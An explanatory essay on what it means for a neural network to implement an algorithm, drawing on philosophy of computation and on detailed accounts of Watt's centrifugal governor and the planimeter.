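# Does matching behaviour show that a neural network implements a named algorithm?

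## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that an automatic training process has adjusted, rather than on instructions that a programmer wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, often report that a network *implements* a known algorithm. For example, it may add numbers using trigonometry, or perform gradient descent, a standard method for reducing an error in small steps. Researchers usually support such a report by showing that the network's outputs, and sometimes the numbers inside it, match what the named algorithm would produce. Whether a match justifies the report depends on what "implements" means, which philosophers and cognitive scientists were debating in relation to brains long before anyone applied the word to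 today's networks.

### One function, many algorithms

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs without specifying how to compute the outputs. An algorithm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, is roughly an explicit, step-by-step procedure for reaching an answer.

*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose a network turns 1 into 4, 2 into 6, 3 into 8 and 4 into 10. It might double the input and then add two, which is 2x+2, or add one and then double the sum, which is 2(x+1). Given a 3, the first procedure produces 6 as an intermediate value and the second produces 4, but both output 8.

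| Input | Intermediate value in 2x+2 | Intermediate value in 2(x+1) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The two procedures give the same output for every number, so checking more answers cannot tell them apart. For an input of 1, even the intermediate values agree. Morrison adds the possibility that the network does no arithmetic and has memorised an output for each of the four inputs.

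Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, points out that if one algorithm computes a function, then indefinitely many do. For example, a procedure that ends by adding n could end by adding 2n − n instead without changing any output. The philosopher Owen Flanagan thought that in such a case we should probably accept both descriptions as genuine explanations of what a computer does. Buller disagrees, because the descriptions are incompatible hypotheses about the states the computer passes through, and at most one of them is true of a given machine.

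### Levels of description, and two standards of equivalence

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can explain a machine that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, carry them over to neural networks. At the computational level one asks what the machine works out, and why that is the appropriate thing to work out. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and by what procedure it gets from one to the other. At the implementation level one asks how physical parts carry the procedure out. In Morrison's example the computational level is the table of inputs and outputs, the algorithmic level is the choice between 2x+2 and 2(x+1), and the implementation level is whatever hardware does the work. (Marr's name for the hardware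 level is a little unfortunate here. To say that something *implements an algorithm* is to relate the hardware level to the algorithmic one.)

Researchers know the implementation level of a neural network almost completely, because they can read and change any number in it. They usually do not know the algorithmic level.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used a slightly different set of three levels, and a desk calculator shows why he wanted more than one. If its printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. But the calculator also takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, even though it adds large and small numbers equally fast. Pylyshyn observes in *What is Cognitive Science?* that explaining this difference requires describing the method the calculator uses. A list of correct logarithms would not explain it.

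Cognitive scientists call two procedures *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also compute those outputs in the same way. Buller defines strong equivalence as requiring that, for any system that can execute both procedures, each intermediate state it occupies in executing one has exactly one counterpart in executing the other, and whenever one state leads to the next, its counterpart leads to the next one's counterpart. Adding n and adding 2n − n are not strongly equivalent, because the second procedure has extra intermediate states.

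However, the definition is loose enough that our two small algorithms satisfy it if we pair each value of 2x with the matching value of x+1, because each algorithm has a single intermediate state that leads to the same output. To distinguish them, we must also restrict which pairings count or require each step to be the same operation. Pylyshyn set a similar requirement in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a 1984 chapter. He held that an algorithm runs directly on a machine only if the machine has a basic operation matching each elementary step, and that nobody can claim strong equivalence for a model of the mind without independent evidence of what the mind's basic operations are.

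In reports about neural networks, "implements" means strong equivalence. Someone who says a network implements 2(x+1) means that it adds one and then doubles, and would be wrong if the network doubled first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction for explanations of networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the network's internal steps.

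### Inside a trained network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The output is the unit's *activation*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare a small neural network with a simple logical circuit. The circuit takes four digits, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then answers "yes" if both checks gave the same result. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. In the first hidden layer, one unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second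 minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. If the inputs are equal, both activations are 0. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the activations are 1 and 0. Comparing the two activations therefore gives the result of the circuit's first check. Another pair of units does the same for the last two inputs, and the later layers combine the results into an output that is zero or below when the answer is "yes".

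Geiger and colleagues chose those weights themselves, but training normally sets them. Engineers start with random weights and give the network examples for which they know the correct output. A program measures the network's error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. Engineers repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, many times. Nothing in it specifies the intermediate steps by which the network should reach its answers, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people grow neural networks rather than build them.

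*On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025), by contrast, translates known algorithms into networks by hand. In its sorting network, operations that must happen in order go into successive layers, while independent operations can share a layer. We know which algorithm such a network implements because its designer put each step in place. However, a network of this plain layered type has a fixed size, so the number of layers limits how many times a recursive procedure can call itself, and most algorithms will not fit at all.

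Today's language models are mostly *transformers*, and several of the disputed claims concern them. A transformer splits its text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of activations for each position in the text. In most layers, the positions exchange information through a step called *attention*. For each position, the network scores every position it may draw on (in a model that writes text, the position itself and those before it). It turns the scores into shares that add up to one, uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the original position's list. A further set of units then processes each position separately. The network computes the shares afresh for each text, using weights it learned in training, so the shares are not themselves weights in the sense above. In a prompt such as "2 gives 6, 5 gives 12, 3 gives",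 attention lets the last position draw on the two worked examples, which is how a transformer can pick up a pattern from its prompt while its weights stay the same.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a network implements a named algorithm comes in four grades. The weakest is that the network's outputs match the algorithm's on the tested inputs. Our network's outputs match for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, but they would also match if the network had only memorised a table of answers.

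The next grade of evidence is a match on new kinds of input, such as negative numbers, fractions, or numbers much larger than any in training. A memorised table has no entry for 5,000, so success there counts against memorisation, but it doesn't distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1). Failures can be more informative than successes at this grade. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying behaviour in edge cases and how it breaks down, since different algorithms may go wrong in different ways.

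Researchers can also check whether the network's activations match the algorithm's intermediate values. They often use a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. If the probe can multiply and add a constant, recovering x+1 from the middle of the network doesn't show that the network computes 2(x+1) rather than 2x+2. Doubling x+1 and subtracting two gives 2x, so such a probe will find both quantities or neither.

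The strongest of the four grades is a match under *intervention*, in which researchers change activations while the network runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, when the four-digit network receives the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first two digits differ, the last two are equal, and the answer is "no". Researchers then replace the activations of the first pair of units with the ones they have when the first two digits are equal, and change nothing else. The circuit predicts that the answer will switch to "yes", and it does. Unlike a probe, this swap, called an interchange intervention, tests whether the later layers use those activations in the way the algorithm requires.

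Saying that a network implements an algorithm requires a translation between the two that specifies which activations stand for which step. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines this translation formally as a map from a network's states to an algorithm's states. How much freedom researchers should have in choosing that map is one of the harder questions in the field. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the algorithmic level as the least constrained of Marr's three levels and the most difficult to identify. Behaviour or activations alone are seldom enough to identify the algorithm.

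### Rival accounts of implementation

So far we have assumed that a network implements an algorithm when its parts correspond to the algorithm's steps, which Morrison describes as the standard view both among philosophers and in mechanistic interpretability. Geiger and colleagues recount that early versions of this view, such as Hilary Putnam's in 1967, required only some mapping under which a system's changes of state follow the algorithm's. Critics replied with *triviality arguments*, objecting that almost any object passes through a series of distinct states, which can be labelled to follow an algorithm. If we label a rock's state at noon "3", its state a minute later "4" and its state a minute after that "8", the rock has computed 2(x+1) for x = 3. David Chalmers responded by requiring that a system have distinct parts whose causal relations mirror the structure of the computation. The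 rock fails this test because nothing about it determines what would have followed if the input had been 5. Geiger and colleagues express the causal requirement as *causal abstraction*, under which interventions on the network must have effects that match those of the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

Morrison objects to the parts view on practical grounds. When he wrote, researchers had found such parts for only a few tasks in a few networks, and he suspects that most networks do not have them. He proposes instead that the algorithm a network implements depends on how quickly the network learns other tasks.

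Some researchers judge whether a network implements an algorithm by behaviour alone, provided that includes how the network generalises to new inputs. Morrison finds this approach in work on compositionality (the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways) and on transitive inference (concluding that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C). This standard is easy to apply, and matching outputs over a wide enough range of inputs would meet it. However, it treats 2x+2 and 2(x+1) as the same algorithm, even though they reach the same outputs through different steps, and "implements" was meant to capture that difference.

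Others deny that algorithms are the right way to understand neural networks. Morrison lists examples from Patricia and Paul Churchland in the 1980s to Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins in 2021. One might object that a network is already an algorithm, since it carries out a definite series of multiplications and additions. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) considers this reply but holds that an algorithm that explains a network should be substantially shorter than the network's own description. It concludes that a network with generic weights should not be expected to have such an algorithm. This only partly supports the deniers, because training does not pick weights at random. It selects weights that do well on a task, and if the task has a short solution, the weights may reflect it, though this has to be checked for each network.

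### Why the procedure matters on untested inputs

Even when a network gives the right answers, it matters how it gets them, mainly because tests cover only some of the inputs it will meet. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making partly as knowing the mechanism well enough to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs.

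In an example Buller takes from Flanagan, a computer calculates (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n. The product is zero for inputs 1 to 5, so the computer returns those inputs unchanged, but for 6 the product is 120 and it returns 126. Someone who saw only the first five outputs would probably guess that the computer copies its input. Looking at the intermediate values would have revealed the multiplication, which copying doesn't require.

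Even when two algorithms agree on every input, it can matter which one a network implements, because trained networks tend to carry out steps only approximately. Suppose a network multiplies by 2.2 when it should double. Given a 3, a network that doubles and then adds 2 produces 6.6 and then 8.6, while one that adds 1 and then doubles produces 4 and then 8.8. The final outputs differ because of the order of the steps, so someone who knew only the function could not predict the difference.

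Knowing the algorithm doesn't guarantee correct predictions of the network's answers either. A network trained only on numbers up to 100 may double those accurately but double 10,000 badly. Anyone who uses the formula to predict its answer for 10,000 assumes that the network follows the formula's steps on the inputs researchers checked, and that it also does so on inputs nobody has checked.

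## How the centrifugal governor and the planimeter work

Philosophers and psychologists have used two mechanical devices to argue that a machine can do a task without going through the steps a programmer would write for it. The centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine at a nearly steady speed. The planimeter measures the area of a figure when someone traces its outline. Both have so few parts that a person can follow everything that happens inside them, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

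### The governor

In the eighteenth century, mill owners wanted steam engines to turn their spinning and weaving machines at a uniform speed. An engine's speed depends on the pressure of the steam and on how much work the engine has to do, and both vary. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the example of an engine that drives several looms. Connecting one more loom gives the engine more work and, without correction, would slow all the looms already running. A worker could correct the speed by turning a throttle valve, which sets how much steam reaches the engine, but might not react quickly enough.

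The governor named after James Watt adjusts a steam engine's throttle valve automatically. *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler, 1993) describes its parts. A vertical spindle turns at a rate that depends directly on the speed of the flywheel, the heavy wheel that the engine drives. Two arms hang from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. The balls swing outwards and upwards when the spindle speeds up, and sink when it slows down. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so that rising arms close the valve and sinking arms open it. The engine therefore gets less steam when it speeds up and more when it slows down.

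### The governor that van Gelder imagined

The philosopher Tim van Gelder asked how someone used to writing software would approach the same problem. His imaginary *computational governor*, as Wheeler reports it, goes through these steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change, calculate the valve adjustment that would bring this about, and make the adjustment.
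4. Go back to step 1.

Such a machine would need a speedometer, a pressure gauge, a device to calculate the difference in speed, another to calculate the valve adjustment, a mechanism to move the valve, and an executive to make the other parts act in the right order.

The arms of Watt's governor respond to the engine's speed and move the valve at the same time, so measuring and adjusting are not separate stages. The governor has no pressure gauge, no part that subtracts one speed from another, and no part that directs the others. The maker sets the desired speed through the length of the arms, the gearing and the linkage, and that speed does not appear anywhere as a number.

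Suppose an engineer disconnects the spindle from the engine and turns it with a separate motor, at a constant speed slightly below the desired one. If the steam pressure then changes, the computational governor will calculate a different adjustment, but the arms of Watt's governor will stay where they are, because the pressure affects them only through the spindle's speed.

The two governors also differ in their timing. *What else could it be?* (2010), a blog post that summarises van Gelder's 1995 paper on the governor, points out that the list of steps doesn't specify how long any step takes. The calculation could take ten years, if that were quick enough to keep the flywheel steady. In Watt's governor, how the arms move at each moment depends on the engine's speed at that moment. The arms do take time to move. If the flywheel suddenly slows, they sink gradually under gravity, so the valve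 opens smoothly.

Van Gelder concluded that Watt's governor neither computes nor represents anything. Other philosophers disagree, but the governor lacks this sequence of steps whichever view is right.

### The equation for the arm angle

Van Gelder describes the arms with an equation for how their angle changes:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

The symbols have these meanings:

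- θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, which is 0 when the arm hangs straight down.
- ω is the speed of the engine in radians per second. (One full turn is about 6.28 radians.)
- n is the gearing, the number of times the spindle turns for each turn of the engine, so nω is the speed of the spindle.
- g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.
- l is the length of the arm.
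- r is a constant for friction at the hinge.
- dθ/dt is how fast the angle is changing, and d²θ/dt² is how fast that rate is itself changing.

The three terms on the right represent rotation, gravity and friction. A ball on an arm of length l circles the spindle at a distance of l sin θ, and the rotation drives it outwards with an acceleration of (nω)² l sin θ. The ball can only swing along an arc, and the component of this acceleration along the arc is (nω)² l sin θ cos θ. Gravity pulls the ball back down the arc with an acceleration of g sin θ. Dividing both by l gives the angular accelerations in the first two terms. The third term is friction, which slows the arm whichever way it moves.

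When the arm has settled, it has neither speed nor acceleration, so dθ/dt and d²θ/dt² are both zero. The equation then reduces to

0 = sin θ × [(nω)² cos θ − g/l]

Either sin θ is zero, which means that the arm hangs straight down, or the bracket is zero, which gives

cos θ = g / (l n²ω²)

For example, take an arm 0.3 m long on a spindle that turns at 7.5 radians per second, about 72 turns a minute. Then l n²ω² is 0.3 × 56.25, or about 16.9, and cos θ is 9.81/16.9, or about 0.58. The arm settles near 54 degrees. If the spindle turns 5% faster, cos θ falls to about 0.53 and the arm settles near 58 degrees. Below about 5.7 radians per second, the formula gives a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible, so the arms hang straight down and the governor does not respond to small changes of speed.

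Finding the angle this way involves squaring a speed, dividing, and looking up an inverse cosine, none of which the governor does. An arm below its settling angle rises because the outward effect of the rotation is stronger than gravity, and an arm above it sinks because gravity is stronger. The arm comes to rest where the two effects balance, and an engineer can use the formula to predict that angle.

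The equation covers only half of the system, because it treats the engine's speed as given. But the speed depends on the valve opening, which depends on the angle of the arms. A full description also needs an equation for the engine, in which the arm angle helps determine how the speed changes. Van Gelder calls two systems *coupled* when each affects how the other changes.

### The planimeter

Surveyors and engineers often need the area of a shape that has no simple formula, such as a lake on a map. In 1854 the Swiss mathematician Jakob Amsler invented a small instrument for this, the polar planimeter. Van der Salm (2018), in *A Mathematical Explanation of the Polar Planimeter of Jakob Amsler-Laffon*, reports that Amsler had produced more than 50,000 planimeters by the late nineteenth century. Amsler also designed the linear planimeter, whose mathematics is slightly simpler.

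The main part of a linear or polar planimeter is a rod called the tracer arm. The user moves one end of it, the tracer point, once around the outline of the figure. In a linear planimeter, the other end slides along a straight track. In a polar planimeter, a hinge joins that end to a second rod, the pole arm. The far end of the pole arm, called the pole, stays at a fixed point on the paper, so the hinge can move only along a circle around it.

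A small wheel sits on the tracer arm, with its axle parallel to the arm, and rests on the paper. It rolls when it moves at right angles to the arm and slides without turning when it moves along the arm. In a slanting movement it does both, and it turns only by the part of the movement at right angles to the arm. Foote and Sandifer, in *Area Without Integration*, introduce this idea with the small wheel that people run along a map to measure a route. Someone who follows a 20-inch route with the wheel held 7 degrees out of line gets a reading of 20 × cos 7°, or 19.85 inches, because the wheel slides a little sideways the whole way.

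The planimeter's wheel can also roll backwards, which reduces its reading. Its *net roll* is the distance it has rolled forwards minus the distance backwards. Once the tracer point is back where it started, the area of the figure equals the length of the tracer arm times the net roll.

Suppose a linear planimeter has a 10 cm arm and the figure is a square with 5 cm sides and an area of 25 cm². To keep the arithmetic simple, the wheel is at the tracer point and the bottom side of the square lies on the line of the track. The user traces the square anticlockwise from its bottom left corner.

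| Side | Angle of the arm to the track | Roll of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom, left to right | 0° throughout | 0 |
| Right, upwards | rises from 0° to 30° | 4.78 cm forwards |
| Top, right to left | 30° throughout | 2.50 cm forwards |
| Left, downwards | falls from 30° to 0° | 4.78 cm backwards |

Along the bottom, the tracer point moves in the direction of the arm, so the wheel only slides. The rolls on the right and left sides cancel. Along the top, the arm is at 30 degrees to the movement, and since the sine of 30 degrees is one half, the wheel rolls half of the 5 cm. The net roll is therefore 2.5 cm, and multiplying it by the arm's length of 10 cm gives the area, 25 square cm.

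A person calculating this area would measure two sides and multiply 5 by 5. The planimeter has no part that measures a side, and its intermediate readings are not partial results of that multiplication. Just before the user traces the last side, the wheel has rolled 7.28 cm, which would correspond to 72.8 cm², nearly three times the correct area.

Even the multiplication by the length of the arm happens before the measurement, when the planimeter's scale is designed. Foote and Sandifer explain that the wheel of a commercial planimeter carries a scale with this factor built in, so the user reads the area directly.

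### Why the roll gives the area

The usual modern proof relies on Green's theorem, a result in calculus that relates a total taken around a closed outline to a total taken over the region inside. Let P and Q be two quantities that vary smoothly from point to point. As the tracer point goes round anticlockwise, multiply each small movement to the right, dx, by P and each small movement upwards, dy, by Q, and add everything up. According to Green's theorem,

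∮ (P dx + Q dy) = ∬ (∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y) dx dy

The left side is the total around the outline, and the right side is a total over the region. The term ∂Q/∂x is how fast Q changes as one moves right, and ∂P/∂y is how fast P changes as one moves up.

For the linear planimeter, let the track be the horizontal axis, let L be the length of the tracer arm, and let the tracer point be at (x, y). The arm's other end is on the track, so by Pythagoras's theorem it lies a horizontal distance of √(L² − y²) behind the tracer point. The arm therefore points in the direction (√(L² − y²), y), and the direction at right angles to it is (−y, √(L² − y²)). Dividing by L gives this direction a length of one. The wheel rolls by the part of each movement that lies in this direction, so

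net roll = (1/L) ∮ [−y dx + √(L² − y²) dy]

Here P is −y and Q is √(L² − y²). Q does not depend on x, so ∂Q/∂x is 0, and ∂P/∂y is −1. The quantity to add up over the region, ∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y, is 1 everywhere, so the total is the region's area. The net roll is this area divided by L, so multiplying the net roll by L gives the area.

Real planimeters have the wheel somewhere else on the arm. This changes how far the wheel rolls along each side of the figure by an amount proportional to the angle the arm turns. The arm ends the circuit at its original angle, so the changes add up to zero.

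In a polar planimeter the hinge moves on a circle, so its position (a, b) depends on both x and y in a more complicated way. Eggers (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Compensating Polar Planimeter*, shows that the quantity to add up over the region is now 2 − (∂a/∂x + ∂b/∂y). He then proves that the part in brackets is always 1, so the quantity is again 1 and the formula for the area is the same.

However, his proof requires the pole to be outside the figure. If the pole is inside, the hinge goes all the way round its circle and the user has to add a fixed area to the reading. With the wheel at the tracer point, this area is π times the difference between the squares of the two arm lengths. For a pole arm of 15 cm and a tracer arm of 10 cm, it is about 393 cm². If the user traces a circle of exactly this area centred on the pole, the wheel slides without rolling and reads zero. Eggers notes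 that most makers measured the area of this *neutral circle* for each instrument and supplied the figure with it.

Amsler probably did not know Green's theorem when he invented the planimeter. Van der Salm points out that George Green's 1828 essay had circulated only in a small local edition before a mathematical journal reprinted it in parts between 1850 and 1854. Amsler explained his planimeter with a geometrical argument about the area a moving rod sweeps out.

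Foote (2009) gives a proof of this kind in *How Planimeters Work* and credits it largely to an 1894 report by O. Henrici. When the arm moves sideways without turning, it sweeps over a parallelogram whose area is the arm's length times the roll. When the arm turns, it sweeps over further area, but these contributions cancel over a full circuit. If areas swept backwards count as negative, the total swept area equals the area inside the tracer point's path minus the area inside the path of the arm's other end. The other end only moves back and forth along a line or an arc, so its path encloses no area. The area of the figure is therefore the arm's length times the net roll.

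The two proofs reach the same formula through different intermediate quantities. Green's theorem uses rates of change at every point inside the figure, where the tracer point never goes, while Henrici's argument uses parallelograms. Both correctly explain why the reading equals the area, but neither lists the operations that the planimeter performs.

### Smart and rote instruments

In *On the possibility of "smart" perceptual mechanisms*, the psychologist Sverker Runeson (1977) used the planimeter to question the common assumption that perception must first register simple quantities, such as lengths, and then combine them into complex ones, such as areas. He distinguished two kinds of instrument. *Rote* instruments contain many components of a few simple types, connected according to a program, and the same instrument can do a new task if it is given a new program. *Smart* instruments contain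 a few specialised components that exploit the peculiarities of one kind of task, so a new task requires a new instrument. *Runeson on rote versus smart mechanisms* (2010), a critical blog post, quotes his explanation of the distinction at length.

A rote instrument for area would measure lengths and calculate the area from them. The planimeter registers area without measuring any length, which makes it poor at things that a ruler does easily. For example, its reading doesn't give the length of a rectangle's longer side. A square with sides of 5 cm and a rectangle of 10 cm by 2.5 cm have the same area, so they produce the same net roll. Tracing one side out and back doesn't help either, because the wheel's roll on the way back cancels its roll on the way out. *"Smart" perceptual mechanisms* (2010), a blog post about Runeson's article, concludes that what counts as a simple quantity depends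 on the measuring device. Length is simple for a ruler, but getting lengths out of a planimeter would take a huge amount of computation.

Runeson suggested that animals may have evolved smart mechanisms suited to the conditions in which they live. The planimeter shows that this is possible, because it registers a complex quantity without registering the simpler ones first. Showing that eyes or brains work this way would take experiments on perception.

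Critics have also found the distinction hard to apply. According to the post that quotes Runeson, circuits of nerve cells fit his description of rote instruments quite well, if changes in the connections between cells count as programming. The post also raises the question of whether a mechanism must be for finding fruit, finding food or seeing in general to count as specialised. A reader replied that "specialised" means suited to detecting complex quantities directly, but the author objected that this explains smart mechanisms in terms of smart detection, which is just as unclear. A follow-up post, *What's the "Target" of Runeson's Smart-Rote Distinction* (2010), adds that some mechanisms seem to have features of both kinds. Modern digital planimeters may be an example, since Foote and Sandifer describe them as having built-in calculators but the same mechanics as Amsler's.

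Runeson's definitions combine the question of what an instrument is made of with the question of whether it registers simple quantities before complex ones. Only the second question is relevant to which algorithm a neural network implements. A network would count as rote based on its components, with its weights as the program, but this doesn't tell us whether a network that outputs an area computes any lengths first.

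### How the devices go wrong

Weinberger points out that a governed engine's speed depends weakly on its load, as the standard equations already imply, although textbooks often describe the governor as keeping the speed constant. A heavier load needs more steam for as long as it lasts, so the valve has to stay further open. The linkage ties the valve to the arms, so the arms have to stay lower, and they only settle lower if the spindle turns more slowly. Suppose a light load needs the valve position that goes with an arm angle of 58 degrees, and a heavy load needs the one that goes with 54 degrees. By the earlier calculation, the spindle will turn at about 7.9 radians per second under the light load, and at about 7.5 under the heavy one for as long as that load lasts.

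Van Gelder's computational governor would not have this error. Each time round its loop, it compares the engine's speed with the desired speed and adjusts the valve if the two differ, so it would keep opening the valve until the engine was back at the desired speed, to within the accuracy of its instruments. Its typical error would come from the delay between measurement and correction because, as *What else could it be?* explains, the correction may no longer suit the state of the engine by the time it is made. An engineer could therefore find evidence against the computational governor without opening the case, by measuring the steady speed under a light load and again under a heavy one.

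CodeCogs' *Engine governors*, an engineering reference page, calls a governor *isochronous* if its balls settle at the same speed whatever their distance from the spindle. This design would remove the offset, but the governor would be infinitely sensitive, and its balls would always fly to one extreme position or the other. Less extreme governors can also be too sensitive. Their arms correct too strongly, so the engine runs alternately too fast and too slow, which engineers call *hunting*. Hunting is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the offset, because a step-by-step controller that acts on old measurements can also overshoot repeatedly. To tell the two mechanisms apart, an engineer would have to find out what changes the oscillation. In the computational governor, it should depend on the time between measurements. Watt's governor takes no separate measurements, and its hunting depends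 on such things as friction at the hinges and how far the linkage moves the valve.

The planimeter's errors come from its wheel. Suppose a glossy patch of paper makes the wheel slip while the user traces the right side of the 5 cm square, so that it loses 2% of its roll on that side only. The wheel rolls 0.096 cm too little there, and its roll along the left side does not make up for the loss. The reading is about 24.0 cm² instead of 25, an error of nearly 4%. Someone who measured two sides with a ruler and misread one by 2% would get an area that was off by only 2%.

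Eggers shows that if the wheel's axle is not quite parallel to the arm, the wheel also records some of the movement along the arm. The amount depends on the path of the tracer point, so adjusting the scale cannot remove the error. For the linear planimeter in our example, with its axle one degree out of line, the error for the square is about 0.12 cm² if the bottom side lies on the track and about 0.31 cm² if the square lies 3 cm further away. A calculation from the lengths of the sides would give the same answer in both places. In 1894 Gottlieb Coradi introduced a polar planimeter that partly solves the problem. The user can set it up with the hinge on either side of the line from the pole to the tracer point, and averaging the readings from the two positions cancels the errors from the misaligned axle.

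Some instruments measured area in a way closer to calculation. *Hair planimeters*, by David Green, describes several that people used before polar planimeters became common, all of which treat the figure as a set of parallel slices. The simplest calculation of this kind multiplies the length of each slice by its width and adds up the results. For a circle with a radius of 5 cm, whose area is 78.5 cm², five slices measured along their middles give 80.7 cm² and ten give 79.3 cm². The error comes from treating curved edges as straight, and it shrinks as the slices get thinner. A polar planimeter avoids this error because it doesn't divide the figure into slices. Foote and Sandifer stress that a perfectly made planimeter gives the exact area if the user traces the figure perfectly.

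Both devices succeed at tasks that formulas describe without carrying out the steps a person would use to apply those formulas, so success at such a task does not show that a device carries out those steps. A device that does carry them out can also succeed, as van Gelder's computational governor would. Errors can help decide between particular candidates, as the offset does for the two governors, but they rarely leave only one. For example, an engineer could program a computer to solve van Gelder's equation many times a second and move the valve accordingly. If it did this often enough, the engine would show the same offset and hunting as it does under Watt's governor, even though the computer works through a sequence of calculations and the spindle and arms do not.

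## Whether the governor and the planimeter compute

Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about van Gelder's conclusion that Watt's governor neither computes nor represents anything. As *What else could it be?* explains, he was answering people who thought the mind must be a computer because they could not imagine an alternative, and the governor was his example of one. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "compute", which can mean that a device computes at all or that it computes by a particular procedure.

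### Van Gelder's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. To compute is to manipulate representations in a sequence of steps. A representation is a state of a device that stands in for something else, so that the device can behave appropriately towards that thing.
2. The governor contains no representations.
3. The governor has no separate steps.

It follows that the governor does not compute. Given the definition in premise 1, either of the other two premises is enough for this conclusion. A critic who thinks the governor computes must therefore reject the definition or show that the governor has both representations and steps.

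The computational governor fits the definition. One of its states represents the actual speed and another the desired speed, and subtracting one from the other gives a state that represents the difference. Van Gelder thought that a device with representations will usually also work in steps, repeat them in a cycle and have specialised parts that pass messages to one another.

Wheeler considers the complaint that van Gelder made his computational governor needlessly elaborate, because a simpler one could measure the speed and look up the valve setting in a table. Wheeler replies that the simpler governor would still measure, then look up, then act, while Watt's governor does not separate these stages.

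### Definitions of computing

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objects that van Gelder's definition is too narrow. Van Gelder took it from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that thinking requires a system that manipulates symbols. But Newell and Simon regarded such systems as only one kind of computer. Eliasmith prefers Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski's definition, in which a computer is a physical device whose states cause one another. The governor and a kettle both meet this definition, so calling something a computer in this sense tells us almost nothing about how it works.

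Analogue computation lies between these extremes. An analogue computer uses continuously varying quantities, such as a voltage or the rotation of a shaft, and its builder makes them obey the same equations as the quantities in a problem. Around 1930, Vannevar Bush and his colleagues built the differential analyser, a mechanical computer that found integrals with small wheels rolling on turning discs. The planimeter also finds an integral with a rolling wheel, so anyone who counts the differential analyser as a computer has a good reason to count the planimeter too.

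The planimeter's intermediate readings can also have a meaning. If the wheel sits at the middle of the tracer arm, its net roll times the arm's length always equals the area the arm has swept so far, with backward sweeps counted as negative. For the 5 cm square and 10 cm arm in the earlier example, this running total is 0 cm² after the bottom side, 21.7 cm² after the right side, 46.7 cm² after the top and 25 cm² after the left side. The planimeter therefore has a state that stands for an area, but this state changes smoothly rather than in steps. If analogue machines compute, van Gelder's definition is wrong to require steps.

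One could also call the governor an analogue computer because it turns engine speeds into valve openings. According to Wheeler, van Gelder accepted this description but said it missed his point, since he had never denied that the governor solves the problem of regulating the engine. Wheeler adds that physically implementing a mathematical function is far too weak a notion of computing to explain thought. The description also holds only when the arms have settled. At 7.5 radians per second, the arms in our example settle near 54 degrees, but arms still sinking from 58 degrees give a different valve opening at the same speed.

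In *The Cognitive Basis of Computation*, Hutto, Myin and colleagues report an example from the philosopher Towl. We can describe colliding balls on a pool table as adding vectors (quantities with a size and a direction), but this adds nothing to our explanation of the game. Towl thought this would change if we used the balls to work out sums. By this standard, the planimeter computes because people use it to find areas. A governor on an engine does not, but someone could take it off, turn the spindle at a chosen speed and use the arm angle to find an inverse cosine. The governor would then compute, although its mechanism would not have changed.

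### Whether the arm angle represents the engine's speed

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel argued that the governor does contain a representation. In his account, representation involves something represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that relies on that state. In the governor, the angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed, and the valve relies on that angle. A flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can pass on to the valve.

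Van Gelder denies that the angle is a representation, partly because standard explanations of the governor never use the word "representation". Bechtel replies that these explanations, like van Gelder's own, do mention a state that the valve relies on in place of the speed.

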